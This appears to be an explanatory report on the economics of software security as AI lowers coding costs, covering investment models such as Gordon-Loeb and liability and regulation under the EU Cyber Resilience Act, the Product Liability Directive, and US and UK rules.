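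A software firm decides how much to spend on security, but others often bear the loss when that security fails. If a flaw in a scheduling program shuts down a hospital, the program's maker may lose a customer, but the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. Liability law can shift some of that loss back to the maker.

### Shipping first and patching later

A program often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching to a rival can be expensive. Anderson argues that such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so arriving early is an advantage. The attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" can therefore be rational. A new platform also needs other firms to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder, so its maker has a reason to leave security out until customers are locked in.

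In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a second reason to ship early: one patch can repair every copy of a program. Suppose a firm can spend an extra month fixing flaws before release, or release now and pay an extra $200,000 to patch them later. If waiting costs $1 in profit per customer, a firm with 10,000 customers would lose $10,000 by waiting, so it should wait. A firm with a million customers would lose $1 million, so it should ship now. A carmaker doesn't have this incentive, because the cost of a recall grows with the number of cars.

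Shipping early isn't always bad for customers, because they get the product sooner. The published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006) shows in a model that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two firms compete, the one whose product customers value more releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but it invests more in patching.

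This depends on customers installing the patches. August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, say patching has worked less well than people hoped, partly because users who can choose whether to install updates have too little incentive to do so. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011) found that patches can make society better off if they are cheap to install or write.

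AI could make testing before release cheaper, but it could do the same for patches. If the extra month in the example shrinks to about a week and the patches cost a quarter as much, the large firm would lose $250,000 by delaying release and spend $50,000 on patches, so it would still ship first and patch later.

### Security that buyers can't see

Anderson also applies a well-known argument about used cars to software. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and worth $3,000, half are bad and worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers can see features in a demonstration, but they can't easily see whether the code is secure. A firm that spends more on security may therefore be unable to charge for it.

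Independent evaluation could help, depending on who pays. Under the Orange Book, an early US scheme, the government evaluated products it intended to rely on. Under its international successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial evaluator and can shop around for an easy one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them.

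Cheap AI testing might let large customers examine products themselves, which would weaken the used-car problem. But they would need access to the code or a test copy, and a way to tell serious findings from trivial ones.

### How much protection is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend if it cares only about its own losses. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds now, and *S* the lower chance after the firm spends *z* on security. *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The firm chooses *z* to maximise:

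> Net benefit = (*v* − *S*) × *L* − *z*

It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces risk. In one of the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, the simplest case is *S* = *v* / (1 + *αz*), where *α* measures how productive security spending is. The best amount to spend is then:

> *z** = (√(*αvL*) − 1) / *α*, or nothing if *αvL* is 1 or less

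Suppose a firm is certain to be attacked, and the attack has a 50% chance of success and would cost the firm $400,000 if it succeeded. The expected loss is then $200,000. The table uses an *α* of 0.00001, a value Gordon and Loeb use, and shows what happens if AI makes each dollar of security spending more productive.

| Productivity of security spending | Best amount to spend | Share of expected loss | Chance that the attack succeeds |
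|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original | $0 | 0% | 50% |
| Original | $41,400 | 21% | 35% |
| Twice | $50,000 | 25% | 25% |
| Four times | $45,700 | 23% | 18% |
| Ten times | $34,700 | 17% | 11% |

As security gets cheaper, a firm that spent nothing on it starts to spend, and then spends more. Beyond a certain point, it spends less as the price falls further, but its risk keeps falling. A rise or fall in a firm's security budget therefore doesn't show by itself whether the firm has become safer.

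Gordon and Loeb proved that for both of their families of curves, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), later work extended this to every curve that is *log-convex*. On such a curve, no extra dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

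The reason is short. If *u* is the fraction of the original risk that remains at the best level of spending, log-convexity implies that:

> *z** ≤ *vL* × *u* × ln(1/*u*)

The product *u* × ln(1/*u*) is never larger than 1/*e*. Further spending can do little for a firm that has already removed most of its risk, and a firm that has removed only a little can't have spent much that was worth spending.

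The 37% is an upper limit on spending as a share of expected loss, not a recommended budget. It also relies on the strong assumptions that the firm treats a gamble and its average outcome as equally good, faces only one threat, and has no fixed costs for new security measures. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and say the model isn't meant for protecting national assets. All decisions in the model happen at once, so it leaves out any advantage from reaching the market first. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) relaxes one of these assumptions by letting attacks arrive over time in clusters.

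Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applied to every curve that met their conditions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it doesn't. The counterexamples use protection that becomes complete, or almost complete, at some finite cost, so each dollar removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk. In one, the firm has an expected loss of $200,000 and complete protection costs about $267,000. The firm should spend about $89,000, or 44% of the expected loss. With other curves that meet the original conditions, the figure reaches nearly 50%. If the curve's second derivative is allowed to jump, the figure can approach 100%.

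Some software projects may resemble Willemson's curves more than the original ones. Translating half of a program into a memory-safe language leaves the other half open to attack, and translating the rest can remove nearly all the remaining memory errors. A firm that applied the 37% rule to such a project might wrongly reject it.

The second family in the original paper also implies that a firm could rationally neglect its worst old code while improving code already in fair condition. With the same *α* and a loss of $400,000, the firm should spend nothing on a system if an attack has more than about a 70% chance of success, because small improvements hardly help.

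These calculations all show what is best for the firm. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension that adds other people's losses. If the attack in the example also cost outsiders $1.6 million, the best level of spending for society would be about $216,000, over five times what the firm would choose.

### Dividing cheaper code between features and security

A simple model shows what a firm might do when AI makes all its work more productive. Suppose the firm values *F* units of features and *S* units of security at:

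> 9 ln *F* + 1 ln *S*

The logarithms mean that a 10% increase in features is worth the same however many features there already are, and likewise for security. With 100 units of effort, the firm gets the most value from 90 units of features and 10 of security. If productivity triples, it chooses 270 and 30, so the amount of security work triples but its share of the total stays at a tenth.

A firm that keeps spending the same share of its effort on security can still accumulate vulnerabilities faster once AI speeds up its work. Suppose each unit of features adds one vulnerability and each unit of security work removes six. Before AI, the firm produces 90 units of features and 10 units of security work a year, so it adds 90 vulnerabilities, removes 60, and ends the year with 30 more. If AI triples both kinds of work, the firm adds 270 vulnerabilities a year and removes 180, so the total grows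 by 90 a year.

If liability for customers' losses doubled the weight the firm gives security, security's share of the work would rise to 2/11, or about 55 of the 300 units. The firm would add about 245 vulnerabilities and remove about 327. In this example, the stock of vulnerabilities stops growing once security gets one-seventh of the work, which requires raising its weight 50% above the original level.

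The constant share follows from the logarithms and the assumption that AI helps everything equally, with no other limits. The table shows what happens when other things change too.

| Invented firm | Features | Security | Security's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Productivity triples | 270 | 30 | 10% |
| The weight on security also doubles | 245 | 55 | 18% |
| Features beyond 200 units are worthless | 200 | 100 | 33% |
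| 150 hours of expert review; security needs two hours a unit, features one | 135 | 7.5 | 5% |
| 150 hours of expert review; security needs none, features one hour a unit | 150 | 150 | 50% |

If demand for features is saturated, a firm could move a lot of effort to security. Use of new apps is flat in the app store data, which suggests that some markets may be near that point. But the model assumes that the firm uses all its capacity, and a real firm might cut staff instead of moving them to security.

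A shortage of review time can raise or lower security's share of a firm's work. If security changes need more expert attention than features do, the firm may do less security work than it did before AI, even though code now costs a third as much to write. If automatic tests can check security work reliably, the spare capacity goes to security. Improvements in checking code may therefore affect the balance between security and features more than improvements in writing it.

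### When attacks get cheaper too

Cheaper attacks raise a firm's expected losses, which should lead it to give security more weight. The size of this effect depends on how much better defenders also become at searching for vulnerabilities.

Anderson's 2001 paper has a useful example. A program contains a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one. A defender tests for 10 million hours and finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of finding the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which don't follow from the stated figures.)

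The next table extends the example by increasing both sides' testing by the same factor, assuming the defender fixes everything it finds within the year.

| Testing by both sides | Bugs the attacker finds | Of those, bugs the defender has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 example | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | fewer than 0.1 |

Making bugs easier to search for helps the attacker at first and the defender later. With 100 times the original search effort, the attacker has 37 usable bugs instead of one, but with 1,000 times, the defender has found almost all the bugs. Real bugs aren't equally hard to find, so the turning point could come much earlier or later. If repairs lag behind discovery, as they have in many open-source projects, the attacker's advantage will last longer.

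A firm also has to decide how much to spend on preventing attacks and how much on recovering from them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender of an AI system who can pay to find flaws before an attack, to repair them faster afterwards, or both. The best choice may be either, both or neither, depending on the costs to the attacker and the defender. In the paper's simulations, faster repair could reduce how long a system stayed compromised without making a compromise less likely.

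### Share prices, insurers and customers

Markets could correct some of these incentives if investors, insurers or customers punished insecure vendors. Telang and Sunil Wattal's *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007) found that a vendor's shares lost about 0.6% of their value on average when news of a vulnerability came out, and more if no patch was available. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $60 million, far more than most fixes would cost.

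The result is old, and the 0.6% average can't apply today. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, and losing 0.6% for each would have wiped out nearly all its market value. Investors presumably now treat most vulnerabilities as routine. A fall on the day of the news also doesn't show how long the loss lasts.

The company that suffers a breach is often the user of the software, not its maker. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. That could ruin a small firm, but it is only about 0.5% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of $1 billion. The software's maker loses money only if the customer can recover its losses from the maker or takes its business elsewhere. Occasionally a breach hurts a company's share price badly enough that it can threaten the company's survival, so managers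 may worry more than the average cost suggests.

Insurers could put a price on security, because they pay for breaches and so have good reason to find out which products are safe. Anderson notes that insurers' laboratories already test physical equipment for their member companies. But cyber insurers mostly ask how a customer runs its systems, such as whether staff use two-step login and whether there are backups. Those questions put pressure on the software's users. It's much less clear that premiums reward vendors for writing better code, since insurers find it as hard as buyers do to judge how secure a program is.

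Customers may also refuse to pay more for a safer product. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which firms then had no natural incentive to invest in security. But large customers can demand evidence of security before they buy, and a vendor that wants their business may improve the product for everybody. This probably works best when customers have other vendors to choose from.

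### Rewarding programmers directly

A firm that wants safer code still has to persuade its programmers to spend time on it. Rass and colleagues tested a reward for doing so on 84 software engineering students at the University of Klagenfurt. Fourteen teams each built a multiplayer game for Android phones. Eight teams could earn bonus grade points for reducing warnings from security scanners, and the other six could earn the same number for general code quality. The bonus was enough to raise a student's final mark by a full grade.

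The median number of scanner warnings per line was 0.05 in the security group and 0.08 in the other group, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.034). When Rass and colleagues separated the part of each game that ran on the phone from the part that ran on a server, the difference was no longer significant.

This is weak evidence that the reward worked. There were only 14 teams, some instructors taught only one of the groups, and the security teams were larger on average. The scanners also counted ordinary code-quality problems, and 50 to 80 warnings per thousand lines is far too many for most to be real vulnerabilities. An employer who paid for fewer warnings might get code that passes the scan but still lacks a permission check, and coding agents would make that target even easier to meet.

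### Returns to open-source maintainers

Firms can also save money by relying on volunteers' security work. Suppose a flaw in a free component would cost each of 1,000 companies $1,000, and a fix costs $50,000. Together the companies would avoid $1 million in losses by paying for the fix, but no single company would gain from paying for it alone. This is the same problem as with dnsmasq, and AI makes it less severe only if it lowers the cost of a careful fix to what one user would pay.

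AI may also reduce what maintainers get out of their work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models programmers who let an AI agent choose and assemble open-source packages. These programmers don't read the documentation, report bugs or notice the maintainer's paid products. Many maintainers depend on that kind of contact with users for income, reputation or job offers.

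In the model, AI makes new packages cheaper to write, which encourages people to publish them. But if maintainers benefit only from direct users, and 70% of use goes through AI, their return per user falls by 70%, while cheaper development would make up for a fall of only about 11%. In the long run, the number of shared packages falls by 70%. For people to keep developing new packages at the old rate, each AI-mediated user would have to bring maintainers at least 84% of what a direct user does.

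The model predicts more development and better packages in the short run, while AI helps developers but users still deal directly with projects. The long-run figures depend on assumptions that are hard to check. For example, Koren and colleagues used an estimate from a study of video games for how easily users switch between packages. The model also leaves out much of the business software sector and assumes that packages differ only in quality.

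There are some signs of this happening. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever were using the tool. This is only one company, and its revenue may have fallen for other reasons too.

The model doesn't include vulnerabilities. Fewer packages would mean less code to attack, but a maintainer who earns less may also spend less time on repairs, at a time when AI-written reports are adding to the work. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could pay maintainers according to how often their agents use each package, much as a music service pays artists. That scheme wouldn't reward security specifically, because a poorly maintained package with many users would earn more than a well-maintained one with few.

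### Whether security spending will rise unprompted

There are good reasons to expect firms to spend more on security without new laws. The same tools that help programmers also help attackers, so a firm that protects only itself still has more to lose. Choi's model describes this for firms that give AI systems access to their data and operations. If *λ* measures how costly a breach is and *θ* how capable the AI is, the best amount to spend on security for each unit of AI in use is:

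> √(*λθ*) − 1, or nothing if *λθ* is 1 or less

The model assumes firms give more capable systems wider access before they have good controls over them. With *λ* at 4 and Choi's measure of organisational readiness at 5, raising capability from 1 to 4 cuts the firm's best level of AI use from 3 units to 2 but doubles its total security spending from 3 to 6. The firm does this purely to limit its own losses.

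Falling costs also favor more security spending, at least at first. In the Gordon and Loeb example, a firm that had no reason to spend on security starts spending when the work becomes productive enough. Many small firms may be in that position. If demand for features were saturated, developers would have more time for security, and Android's experience with Rust suggests that some security work eventually speeds up development. Firms used Claude Security to patch over 2,100 of their own vulnerabilities in three weeks, without waiting for a law to require it.

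This argument is most convincing for a bank or cloud provider that runs its own software and bears much of the loss when that software fails. Even these firms don't always follow the models. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organisations said they gave AI agents more access than necessary.

The case against starts with vendors whose customers bear the loss, because AI gives these vendors no new reason to count that loss. In the example where outsiders lose $1.6 million and the firm loses $400,000, the firm accepts a 35% chance of a successful attack, when 16% would be best for society. If AI makes security spending ten times as productive, the firm accepts an 11% chance, when 5% would be best. Everyone is safer, but the firm still accepts more than twice as much risk as it should. In this version of the model, that ratio stays the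 same however productive security spending becomes, as long as the firm spends anything on security.

Competition may push vendors further toward features. If AI lets every vendor build features faster, a vendor that pauses for security work falls behind sooner, and cheap patches make it easier to postpone that work. Customers still can't see most of the difference in security. Total spending on security will probably rise anyway, because attacks are a growing threat to the vendors themselves. But the theory gives little reason to expect security's share of the work to rise much at vendors whose customers can't easily leave and would bear most of the damage from an attack.

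## Laws and purchasing rules that reward secure software

Laws can give a vendor a reason to care about losses that would otherwise fall on its customers. They can let regulators fine a vendor for neglecting security, require it to compensate people it harms, or ban the sale of insecure products. Governments can also refuse to buy insecure software. The European Union is putting most of these measures in place. The United States has withdrawn its main purchasing rule for secure software but keeps strict rules for medical devices.

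### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU, wherever the maker is based. It covers a free app if the maker earns money from it in another way, such as by requiring users to provide personal data for advertising. It covers a cloud service only if a product needs the service to work and the product's maker is responsible for it. Medical devices have their own EU rules.

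| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the organisations that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties |

From December 2027, a manufacturer will have to assess a product's security risks and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product's default settings must be secure, and where appropriate it must install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. The manufacturer must also test the product regularly and list at least the outside components it uses directly.

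The Act limits a maker's freedom to ship first and patch later. The maker must repair vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and usually can't charge for the updates. It can limit repairs to the newest version if users can upgrade without paying for the new version or for new equipment. It must also separate security updates from new features where technically feasible, so customers have one less reason to delay installing a fix.

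Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but the Act has stricter rules for products that protect other systems or could do a lot of damage. Makers of password managers, for example, can assess themselves only if they fully apply recognised standards or certification schemes, while makers of firewalls generally need an outside assessment or a certificate.

Breaking the main duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine is one and a half times its annual sales, although authorities must consider the company's size and how serious the breach was.

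The Act's biggest gap is old software. If a maker put a product on the market before 11 December 2027, the main duties apply only if the maker substantially modifies it afterwards. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's intended purpose or affects whether the product meets the security requirements. An ordinary patch shouldn't count, but a major new feature might. The Act may therefore discourage new features more than repairs, but it also gives the maker a reason to leave a badly designed program as it is.

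### Reporting exploited vulnerabilities

The reporting duty already applies. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The deadlines for severe incidents are the same, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour one. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

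Reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was live by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The national team normally shares each report with its counterparts wherever the product is available. It can delay sharing for security reasons, which matters because a collection of reports about unpatched flaws would be valuable to attackers.

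This duty covers products from before December 2027. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, citing guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026, says it continues even after support ends. A manufacturer could therefore have to report attacks on a flaw that it has no duty to repair. Addleshaw Goddard adds that the Act doesn't require manufacturers to search their old products for flaws. This means a manufacturer that monitors its old products closely may have more to report than one that ignores them.

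The EU's cyber reporting rules may still change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on simplifying them, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position is not yet law. The Commission has until September 2028 to report on how well the platform works, so it is too early to say whether the duty speeds up repairs.

### Open source and the companies that use it

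The Act does not treat people who contribute code to somebody else's open-source project as manufacturers. Its main duties also don't apply to maintainers who publish free software without making money from it, and they can accept donations as long as they aren't trying to make a profit. An organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use may be a *steward*. Authorities can't fine stewards, but stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that they must also report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in development.

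Manufacturers that use free components carry most of the responsibility. A company that sells routers containing dnsmasq has to check that dnsmasq doesn't make them insecure. If the company finds a vulnerability in dnsmasq, it must tell the maintainer and deal with the flaw in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the code.

This should reduce the free-riding described earlier, because every user can benefit from a fix that one company writes. But the Act doesn't require companies to pay for a maintainer's time. If 200 manufacturers scan the same component with similar AI tools, its maintainer could get 200 reports of the same flaw. Companies would have to coordinate their reports to avoid this, or pay somebody to sort them.

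### Liability without fault

The European Parliament and Council's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that its maker was careless. A correction published in May 2026 confirms that the directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, but it left unclear what counts as a product.

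According to the recitals (explanatory notes) to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether people install it or use it through the cloud. The directive is therefore broader than the Cyber Resilience Act in the software it covers, but it is much narrower in that it compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm.

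| Invented result of an attack | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A hijacked insulin pump injures a patient | Yes |
| A hijacked boiler floods a home | Yes, for the home but not for a defective boiler |
| Malware destroys a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
| Malware destroys a company's customer records | No |
| A shop can't trade for a week | No |
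| Attackers publish somebody's medical records | Not for the leak itself, though data protection law may help |

The last three rows include much of the harm that ordinary cyberattacks cause. If a flaw in a scheduling program shuts down a hospital, an injured patient may have a claim, but the hospital can't use the directive to recover its own losses. The hospital would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

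An injured person can claim against the product's manufacturer, and also against a component's manufacturer if that component made the product defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer may also be liable. Distributors and some online marketplaces can become liable if they fail to name a responsible company in the EU or their own supplier within a month.

The directive doesn't apply to free software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product can be liable for the component's defects. The directive also lets a small software supplier and a larger manufacturer agree that the manufacturer won't later try to recover compensation from the supplier.

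A manufacturer can't avoid liability by blaming the criminal who carried out the attack or by including a disclaimer in its licence. It also can't argue that the product was safe when sold if the harm came from a faulty update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still under its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, which might include ignoring a security update for months.

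### How partial liability changes spending

The earlier Gordon and Loeb example, in which a successful attack cost the firm $400,000 and outsiders $1.6 million, gives a rough idea of what partial liability might do. Only the share of outsiders' losses that the firm must pay varies in the table.

| Share of outsiders' losses the firm must pay | Best amount to spend | Chance that the attack succeeds |
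|---|---|---|
| None | $41,400 | 35% |
| A quarter | $100,000 | 25% |
| Half | $144,900 | 20% |
| All | $216,200 | 16% |

In this model, making the firm pay a quarter of outsiders' losses more than doubles its security spending, so a law that covers only some kinds of harm could still have a large effect. However, the share the firm pays also depends on how often victims claim and win. If the directive covers half the losses and victims recover compensation for a tenth of those, the firm pays only 5% of outsiders' losses. Insurance could weaken the effect too, unless insurers charge more for insecure products.

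Claims also depend on national legislation, because a directive generally binds companies only through national law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in the Austrian blog post *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Januschewsky, who builds software with Claude Code and will soon test an app with outside users, thinks the liability rules matter more than the EU's AI Act to small firms that make their own software.

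The directive treats AI systems as software. EU lawmakers disagree about whether to also revive a proposal for separate AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### US federal purchasing

The US government tried to use its buying power to make software more secure. After a 2021 executive order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in memorandum M-22-18 (2022) to use software only from producers that confirmed they followed secure development practices from NIST's framework. Producers could usually confirm this without an outside assessment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the confirmation form in March 2024, and agencies had to start collecting it that year.

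A false statement could expose a supplier to prosecution or a civil claim, which gave the form some force. But the form covered a company's practices, and a company can follow good practices and still ship a serious flaw. Agencies also rarely checked what suppliers had signed, since the system relied on self-attestation.

In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stronger version that would have required suppliers to submit evidence for CISA to check. President Trump removed those requirements in June 2025. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the original instructions too, in memorandum M-26-05, calling them unproven and burdensome. Agencies can still ask for the form, but each now decides what assurance it needs.

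A supplier that sells to many agencies now has less reason to expect to lose federal sales if it neglects security. It's hard to tell how much ending the policy has weakened security, because nobody seems to have measured whether suppliers' products improved while it was in force. In the EU, by contrast, the Cyber Resilience Act requires governments to consider a product's compliance when they buy it and lets them set stricter requirements for particular uses.

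### Voluntary pledges and the liability debate

CISA's Secure by Design pledge asked companies to show progress within a year on seven goals, including making multi-factor login more common, getting rid of default passwords and reducing whole classes of vulnerability. Sixty-eight companies signed at the launch in May 2024, and more than 250 had signed by the end of that year. The pledge has no penalty for failure. Companies that already planned to do the work had the best reason to sign, so improvements among signatories don't show what the pledge caused. Two of the officials who led the campaign left CISA in April 2025.

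US software makers face much weaker liability than the new EU directive imposes. Their licences usually disclaim liability for most losses, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial harm. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed a law that would stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability and give a *safe harbour*, or legal protection, to companies that develop software securely, but Congress did not pass one.

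Disagreement over the safe harbour is mainly about what a company should have to prove. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey (2024) suggests making companies liable for certain well-known mistakes, whatever process they followed. For flaws that are harder to avoid, companies that followed good development practices would be protected. Companies would then find it difficult to defend a password written into the code, but not every subtle error would be treated as carelessness. However, someone would have to keep the list of mistakes up to date, and a safe harbour that depends on documents could recreate the weaknesses of the federal form.

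Some states already have safe harbours for organisations that suffer data breaches. Ohio's 2018 law, for example, gives an organisation a defence against certain lawsuits after a breach if it followed a recognised security framework. That rewards companies for running their systems carefully, but it doesn't put pressure on the vendor that wrote the vulnerable code.

### Medical devices

US law is stricter with medical devices because a manufacturer usually needs permission before it can sell one. Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required applications for internet-capable devices to include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. The manufacturer must also list the software components, including open-source ones, and provide updates. If a critical flaw could cause uncontrolled risks, the manufacturer must fix it as soon as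 possible, outside its normal update schedule.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started refusing incomplete applications on this basis in October 2023. A delay could cost a manufacturer months of sales of a new device, so security work has become part of getting the product to market. This removes much of the usual conflict between security and an early release.

The law has less effect on devices already in hospitals because it applies when a manufacturer submits a new application. An old scanner can therefore stay in use for years without meeting the newer requirements. Requiring a new review for every patch could also slow down repairs, so the FDA generally lets manufacturers release changes that only improve security without asking for permission again.

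### The United Kingdom

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 covers consumer devices that can connect to the internet or a network. Since 29 April 2024, it has banned makers from giving every device the same default password. They must also say how to report vulnerabilities and how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

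These rules are easy to check, but they require much less than the EU's. A company has to state a support period, but it can be any length. The rules don't cover software sold on its own, for which the government published a voluntary code of practice in 2025. The UK also hasn't adopted the EU's new liability rules, though the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, began reviewing product liability in 2025.

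UK and US firms that sell in the EU will still have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act there. Maintaining a separate, less secure version for other countries would often cost more than it saved, so customers in those countries will probably get some of the benefit too.

### Evidence that pressure speeds up repairs

The best evidence that outside pressure shifts effort toward security comes from studies of patching. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public, using records from CERT, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and the website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

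For example, suppose a secret flaw has a 1% chance of getting a patch each day. Half of such flaws would have a patch after about 69 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, half would have one after about 27 days.

Disclosure was not random. People may have published the most serious flaws sooner, or waited until a patch was nearly ready, although Arora and colleagues accounted for severity and found similar results in a second dataset. The data are also from the early 2000s, and they show how fast vendors wrote patches, not how many hours the patches took from other work. A vendor might have fixed a public flaw by delaying either a new feature or the repair of an undisclosed flaw.

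In 2021 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws on its list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities by set deadlines, normally two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones. In 2023 it reported that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems exposed to the internet.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by the security-ratings company Bitsight, found a much larger difference across the wider economy. The median time to fix a listed flaw was 174 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. Most of the organisations studied had no legal duty to follow the list. It may have helped them choose what to fix first, but many would have hurried anyway because attackers were already using these flaws.

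Neither comparison isolates the effect of the deadline. A better test would compare federal agencies with similar organisations on the same flaws, before and after the order. Even 174 days is a long time to leave an exploited flaw open, so publishing a list isn't enough for many organisations.

The evidence is also mostly about fixing flaws in existing software. It gives some reason to expect the Cyber Resilience Act's duties to speed up patches, but it doesn't show that companies will design safer software. The reports required by the Act go to authorities first, so they may put less public pressure on vendors than the disclosures Arora and colleagues studied.

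### Paperwork, small firms and hurried patches

A company can produce a risk assessment without improving its product, and AI makes this easier because a model could write a convincing assessment of code that nobody had examined. Authorities can respond by testing products, which the Cyber Resilience Act lets them buy anonymously during coordinated inspections. Whether the Act leads to more secure products or only to more documents will depend heavily on how often authorities test products.

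Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. If assessing and documenting a product costs €60,000 (an invented figure), that is 20% of annual sales for a firm that sells €300,000 a year, but 0.06% for one that sells €100 million. The Act offers small firms simpler documents and lower assessment fees, and authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. As published in 2024, that exemption refers to the wrong paragraph of the article on fines, but its purpose is clear. Small firms still have to send the 72-hour report and meet the security requirements, because a flaw in a door lock is just as dangerous when a small firm makes the lock.

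Some small firms may decide not to sell in the EU or to withdraw apps that earn very little. Buyers would have less choice, but fewer neglected apps would also mean fewer vulnerabilities.

Reporting deadlines could also encourage bad patches. A programmer who has to help write a report within 72 hours has less time for the repair, and AI-written patches sometimes hide a flaw without removing its cause. The Act requires repairs without delay but sets no fixed deadline for them. Under the liability directive, a company can be liable for a missing update as well as for a faulty one, which discourages both delaying a patch and rushing it.

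### Proving that software caused the harm

Even when an injured person doesn't have to prove fault, they still have to prove that the product was defective, that they were harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. The cause can be hard to prove after an attack, because there may be several vulnerable products on the same network and few records of how the attacker got in.

The directive helps the injured person in three ways. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. And if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to disprove each presumption.

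The Cyber Resilience Act should make the second of these much more useful from December 2027. Someone injured through a device with an insecure default setting could point to the breach of the Act instead of explaining what safety the public could expect. The liability rules start a year earlier, so the first claims often won't have this advantage. Later claims about products too old for the Act to cover may not have it either.

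### Cheaper compliance and a higher standard of care

AI will probably lower the cost of complying with these laws, though there is little direct evidence yet. It can help test a product, draft documents and write patches for older versions, which should make five years of support cheaper. People still have to decide which findings are real and check the repairs. If AI finds a thousand flaws in a product, a company that must repair them without delay could face higher costs at first.

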